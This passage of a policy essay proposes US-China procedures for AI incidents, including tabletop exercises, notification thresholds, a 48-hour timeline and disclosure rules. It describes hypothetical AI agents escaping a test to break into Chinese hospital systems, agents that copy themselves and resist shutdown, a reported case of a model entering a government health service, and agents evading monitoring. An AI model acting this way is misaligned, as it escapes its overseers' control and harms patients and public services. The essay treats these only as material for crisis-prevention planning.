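Advocates of slowing AI development would still find the set too mild, because the escaped agents were trying to pass a test, whereas they mainly fear systems that improve themselves faster than people can follow. That danger is harder to turn into a scenario because several of its steps have no precedent. Steven Kelly's team at the Institute for Security and Technology has adapted intelligence agencies' method of listing the signs that would precede a crisis so they can spot it early. The delegations could agree on a few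 such signs for loss of control, for example an agent that copies itself to outside computers and keeps working after its developer tries to shut it down. If either government saw one, a scenario about self-improving AI would go to the top of the next agenda.

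## Using an agreed scenario in the talks

Once the delegations have chosen a scenario, they have to turn it into instructions that a duty officer could follow in the middle of the night. They could do this in six steps. The times are rough guesses.

| Step | Who does the work | What they produce | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on the text | Diplomats and engineers from both countries | One page in English and Chinese | Two weeks |
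| Assess it separately | Each government's own agencies | Written answers to the same questions | One month |
| Compare the answers | Both delegations | A list of disagreements | One day |
| Rehearse the event | The officials who would handle a real one | A record of who decided what, and when | One day |
| Settle the messages | Both delegations, with their leaders' approval | A rule on what to report, and draft wording | Two months |
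| Review the list | Both delegations | A revised scenario or a new one | Every six months |

### From one page to an exercise

The page should refer to "Country A" and "Country B", so that the delegations can swap roles without rewriting it. Each government then takes it home and answers the same questions in writing:

- Who in our government would learn of the event first, and how long after it began?
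- Who could order the AI system's operator to stop it?
- What would we tell the other government on the first day?
- What would we need to hear before we ruled out a deliberate attack?
- What would we do if nobody answered?

As with the lists of scenarios, the delegations should exchange their answers on the same day.

The two sides will sometimes disagree about numbers that each thought were obvious. DefenseScoop (2024) relays a senior official's story from unofficial US-China talks, where a Chinese participant in a discussion of acceptable error rates suggested a "75% safety level". The Americans were shocked that he would accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, though he may have been joking. Without a concrete case, nobody could tell whether he meant a weapon that fires by itself or a tool whose results people check. With an agreed scenario, the delegations could ask whether an officer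 should rely on a tool that misidentifies one helicopter in four.

The next step is a tabletop exercise, in which a facilitator gives participants news of an imaginary event and they say what they would do. The delegations would need separate rooms, different news in each room and a practice version of the incident channel between them. They will already know the agreed scenario, so the facilitator should decide in secret whether the culprit is an escaped agent or a ransomware gang. The exercise should also include a round in which one side never replies.

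No detailed account of a joint US-China exercise on AI appears to be public, although China-US Focus has mentioned simulations in unofficial talks. The better-documented exercises are domestic. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports on a July 2026 CSIS exercise in which members of Congress responded to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and later added signs of foreign interference.

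Such exercises can teach American officials to act on incomplete information. But when participants play both governments, they have to guess what Beijing would say and how long it would take to respond. A joint exercise could supply those facts.

### What the incident channel still lacks

The exercise should end with an agreement on what each government would tell the other. They could apply it through the channel that Trump and Xi announced in September. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reports that the American proposal uses a threat to national security as the test for a warning. This test describes the purpose of a warning but doesn't help an official decide whether to send one.

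Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents to report or what to do after a warning. One side could therefore mistake a technical event for an attack, according to EconoTimes.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make. The table applies them to the channel. The last column gives illustrative answers based on the scenario in which an American developer's agents disable Chinese hospitals.

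| Choice | What the governments have said publicly | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To manage shared risks and prevent misunderstandings | To stop the damage and prevent retaliation |
| Who sends and receives reports | The two governments, with no offices named | A duty officer in each capital, with an engineer on call |
| Which incidents | "Serious" ones | An AI system enters the other country's computers without permission |
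| How much harm must have occurred | Nothing | None |
| Enforcement | Nothing | None, but each side can see when the other is late |
| Anonymity | Nothing | The developer's name stays secret during the emergency |
| What happens after a report | Nothing | An acknowledgement, regular updates and a later review |

The lack of enforcement is less of a defect than it may seem. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. It doesn't limit anyone's AI or change the balance of power. Governments can agree to such a measure quickly, but they can also ignore it without legal consequences.

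Experts disagree about who should run the channel. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, want civilian agencies to run it because political disputes disrupt military contacts especially easily. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a dedicated military hotline, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). He worries that when one country's automated cyber defences respond to suspicious activity, the other could mistake the response for an attack.

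A civilian line of communication is better suited to the hospital scenario, since the people who can stop the agents work for a company, while a military line is better suited to a shooting at sea. The governments could keep both if they wrote down which events each line covers.

### A draft threshold

A notification threshold for the hospital scenario might consist of two rules:

> 1. If a government learns that an AI system run from its territory has entered computers in the other country, it will notify the other government within six hours, unless the operator can show that the system had permission.
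> 2. A government may send a query if an essential service is failing and the traffic responsible appears to come from the other country. The other government will acknowledge the query within one hour and reply within six, even if it can only say that it is still investigating.

The first rule applies even if no harm has occurred. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that both California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act mostly require harm before a developer has to report an incident. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require countries to report any case of a few diseases, such as smallpox, without waiting to see whether it spreads.

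Gomez and colleagues consider a warning before harm occurs justified when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. Escaped agents clearly meet the first condition. They also meet the third, because the developer can see only its agents and the hospitals can see only their computers failing. The second is doubtful, since most escapes would probably do little damage. The case for an early warning therefore depends on keeping the burden of false alarms low.

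#### The first 48 hours

The table applies the draft rules to the hospital scenario, with a few invented details. Time is counted from when the agents break into the Chinese cloud company.

| Hour | What happens | What the rules produce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Saturday noon in Beijing) | The agents break in | Nothing, because neither government knows |
| 5 | An alarm goes off at the American developer, and weekend staff blame a faulty test | Nothing, because the company tells nobody |
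| 24 (Sunday) | The patient-records firm's computers fail | Nothing, because the firm suspects a software fault |
| 30 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to American servers | Beijing sends a query |
| 31 | A duty officer in Washington reads it | An acknowledgement |
| 36 | American officials have called the largest developers | A reply that Washington knows of no American involvement and is still checking |
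| 40 | A second developer finds its agent on a server in Shanghai and can't explain why | Washington sends a notice |
| 44 | The second developer learns that a customer in Shanghai gave the agent access | Washington withdraws the notice |
| 48 (Monday noon) | The first developer still hasn't found its agents | An update with no news |

Under the first rule, the government sends no notice of the real escape, because its developers haven't told it, and then sends a false alarm about a harmless agent. For four hours Beijing may think it has found the culprit, and it could take the withdrawal of the notice for a cover-up. Every notice should therefore state how confident the sender is and whether anything connects the event to the failure under investigation.

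The second rule works much better because the victim starts the process. It still has no effect for the first 30 hours, but Beijing asks a question on Sunday evening instead of spending the night wondering whether to retaliate. The six-hour limit also forces Washington to contact its developers before denying anything.

A domestic rule could close the worst gap by requiring the developer to investigate every unexplained alarm and report an escape to its own government within two hours. Washington would then know by hour 7 and would have to notify Beijing by hour 13, which is 11 hours before the hospitals' computers fail.

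#### False alarms and missed warnings

Requiring harm before a country must report would prevent many false alarms but delay important warnings. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident more narrowly, as an event that puts lives or property in danger and calls for an "urgent large-scale response". Under their definition, Washington would have had no clear reason to report the second developer's agent, but it might also not have reported the escape at the first developer until the computers failed.

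One test in the EU's incident rules for banks and other financial companies is whether an incident lasts more than 24 hours. If the query rule copied only that test, Beijing could not have sent its query until Monday noon.

A real case shows the same trade-off. EconoTimes reports that in June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the draft rule would have required a notice as soon as Washington knew, but Elmgren and Koh's definition probably would not have.

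The draft rule could also produce too many notices. Suppose American agents entered Chinese computers without permission 50 times a year, and only one of those intrusions disrupted an essential service. The officer in Beijing would receive 49 notices about the other intrusions and might stop reading them carefully. The governments could reserve urgent notices for intrusions by agents that the operator can't confirm it has stopped, and list the other intrusions in a weekly message. Gomez and colleagues similarly distinguish incidents that need international coordination from those that only warrant an alert.

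The draft would also miss incidents that nobody had in mind when writing it. Gomez and colleagues tested their own, much broader set of eight criteria on ten incidents. Five led to escalation and two to an alert. The criteria excluded the other three, including an alleged ricin poisoning plot and a case of military targeting, the latter because existing laws exempt military uses. The two governments would therefore need separate rules for a biological attack and a false missile warning. They should also count related incidents together, because a gang that disabled 40 small clinics one at a time might never cause a single failure large enough to justify a query.

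### Lines that nobody answered

Godek and Elmgren model their proposed AI dialogue on the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The two countries would use the dialogue to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents.

The maritime talks have a mixed record. An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001, three years after the two countries signed the agreement. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and they resumed in April 2024. Regular meetings on a narrow subject can evidently resume after a long interruption. They are much less reliable in a crisis, and it is hard to know how many accidents they have prevented.

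Officials also have to request a call on the Defense Telephone Link 48 hours in advance, according to Elmgren and Koh. If an American official asked for one when the hospital computers failed on Sunday, the two sides would not speak until Tuesday. Calls on the older hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision near Hainan.

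When China did not take the American defence secretary's call about the balloon in 2023, its officials may have been unwilling to talk or lacked permission. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University favours the second explanation. She writes that Chinese officials avoid talking to their American counterparts until China's top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer" (quoted by AsiaOne).

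A scenario can help if officials lack permission to reply, because leaders could approve a few messages in advance that commit them to nothing, such as "We have received your query and our engineers are investigating." Jiang suggests that a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. If a form listed those three choices, a duty officer wouldn't have to compose a national position alone.

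No form will help if the leaders want to stay silent. Elmgren and Koh interpret the unused telephone link in 2022 as part of a wider signal of displeasure. The governments could at least send a test message every month. If Chinese officers answered every test but ignored a real query, Washington would know that the silence was probably deliberate. That still wouldn't show that China had attacked anyone, so each government should decide during the exercise how long it would wait and what else it would check before acting.

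The Cold War is a more encouraging example. Before the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, Soviet diplomats in Washington sent urgent messages by telegraph messenger, according to Lawfare. In 1987 the two countries agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which still operate day and night. Al-Sayed (2026) says in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that designing short, standard messages like the centers' would also make governments think through the technical and organisational details.

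The centres also get regular practice because arms-control treaties require routine notices. No such treaty requires notices over the US-China channel. Elmgren and Koh would keep it in working order with regular exchanges outside emergencies, and the weekly list of contained escapes could serve that purpose.

### Who knows and who decides

Al-Sayed points out that the nuclear centres are a poor model in one respect. A government knows when it moves its own missiles, but it may learn of an AI incident only when a company reports it. Al-Sayed therefore considers a similar channel for AI pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies and hold them accountable. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped, but they would start the channel now because that reporting may take too long to mature.

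The first 48 hours partly support both positions. Al-Sayed's objection applies to the first rule, which depends on developers telling their government what happened. It applies less to the second, since Washington can acknowledge a query and call developers without any new law. But developers would not have to answer, and whoever takes the call on a Sunday may have strong reasons to wait for a lawyer.

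*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a domestic reporting system for American AI developers, modelled on those for aviation and civilian nuclear power. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, write that a threshold works only if the people who set it know who will have which data at each stage. Delegations could check this by writing a name beside every row of the 48-hour table and treating any row without one as a gap.

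Neither government has an obvious agency for the work. The arms control department of China's Foreign Ministry is responsible for AI, according to AsiaOne, while several agencies share that responsibility in Washington. Elmgren and Koh suggest pairing diplomats with technical staff on each side. The State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already deals with the leading developers, and China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI. But treasury and trade officials handled AI in September, so they would have to give up some control or attend as well.

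Asia Society warns that the leaders' agreement will create "a channel rather than a process" unless the two governments build agencies with the right skills and powers.

For the hospital scenario, each delegation might bring five people:

- an official who can order a developer to stop a test;
- a diplomat who can approve the messages;
- a health official who knows how long hospitals can manage without their records;
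- an engineer from the government's AI testing agency;
- an engineer from a leading developer.

The company engineer could explain how long it takes to find an escaped agent and whether six hours is a realistic deadline. She has a conflict of interest, since a strict threshold could embarrass her employer. She should therefore attend the technical session and leave before the officials settle the rule or discuss retaliation. Godek and Elmgren would also include industry representatives in working groups on both civilian and military questions.

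Unofficial talks can prepare people whom governments are not ready to send to official ones. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommended bringing more scientists and technical experts into Track II talks and into Track 1.5 talks, which mix officials with outside experts. A dialogue in a related field already brings together former officials, scholars and people from industry. Its eighth round produced the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

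Such a group could try the exercise first and find the steps that make no sense. The officials would still have to repeat it themselves, because experts can't give orders in an emergency, even if they know what to do.

### How much to disclose

Kyle Chan's "selective sharing" would begin with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. The opposite approach is to share nearly everything, as aviation investigators try to do. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigations of near misses without assigning blame, so that lessons from one airline's mistake can protect every other airline's passengers.

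To stop the damage in the hospital scenario, Chinese engineers would need only the internet addresses the agents were using, the passwords they had stolen and the time of their last known activity. None of this reveals much about how the American model works. The developer could stay anonymous for a few days, which would make it easier to report the incident.

Sending the addresses and passwords is less useful for persuading Beijing that the attack was an accident. A government that had ordered the attack could send the same information and blame an escaped agent. Detailed records of what the agents did, and of when staff noticed, would make this lie harder to maintain. But they would also reveal how well an unreleased model can hack, and give prosecutors and patients' families evidence against the developer. Aviation's approach is hard to copy because a model's hacking ability may be a military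 secret, while an airliner's faults rarely are.

The two governments could agree in advance on what to disclose after an accident and when. On the first day, each would share only what the other needs to protect itself. Within a month, a small group of engineers from both countries would examine selected records under supervision, without taking copies. After an American accident, Beijing might still disbelieve the American account, but it would have seen evidence first. American officials should not expect China to follow this arrangement unless they would follow it themselves.

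The delegations should also revisit their one-page text as part of the review. An incident may show that developers find escaped agents much faster than the scenario assumed, or that the first sign comes from a customer instead of an alarm. Changes in technology can also make the text obsolete without any incident. For example, the alarm at hour 5 sounds only if the developer's monitoring can detect the agents. If tests showed that newer agents could avoid it, a rule requiring developers to report alarms would no longer give Beijing its 11 hours of warning.
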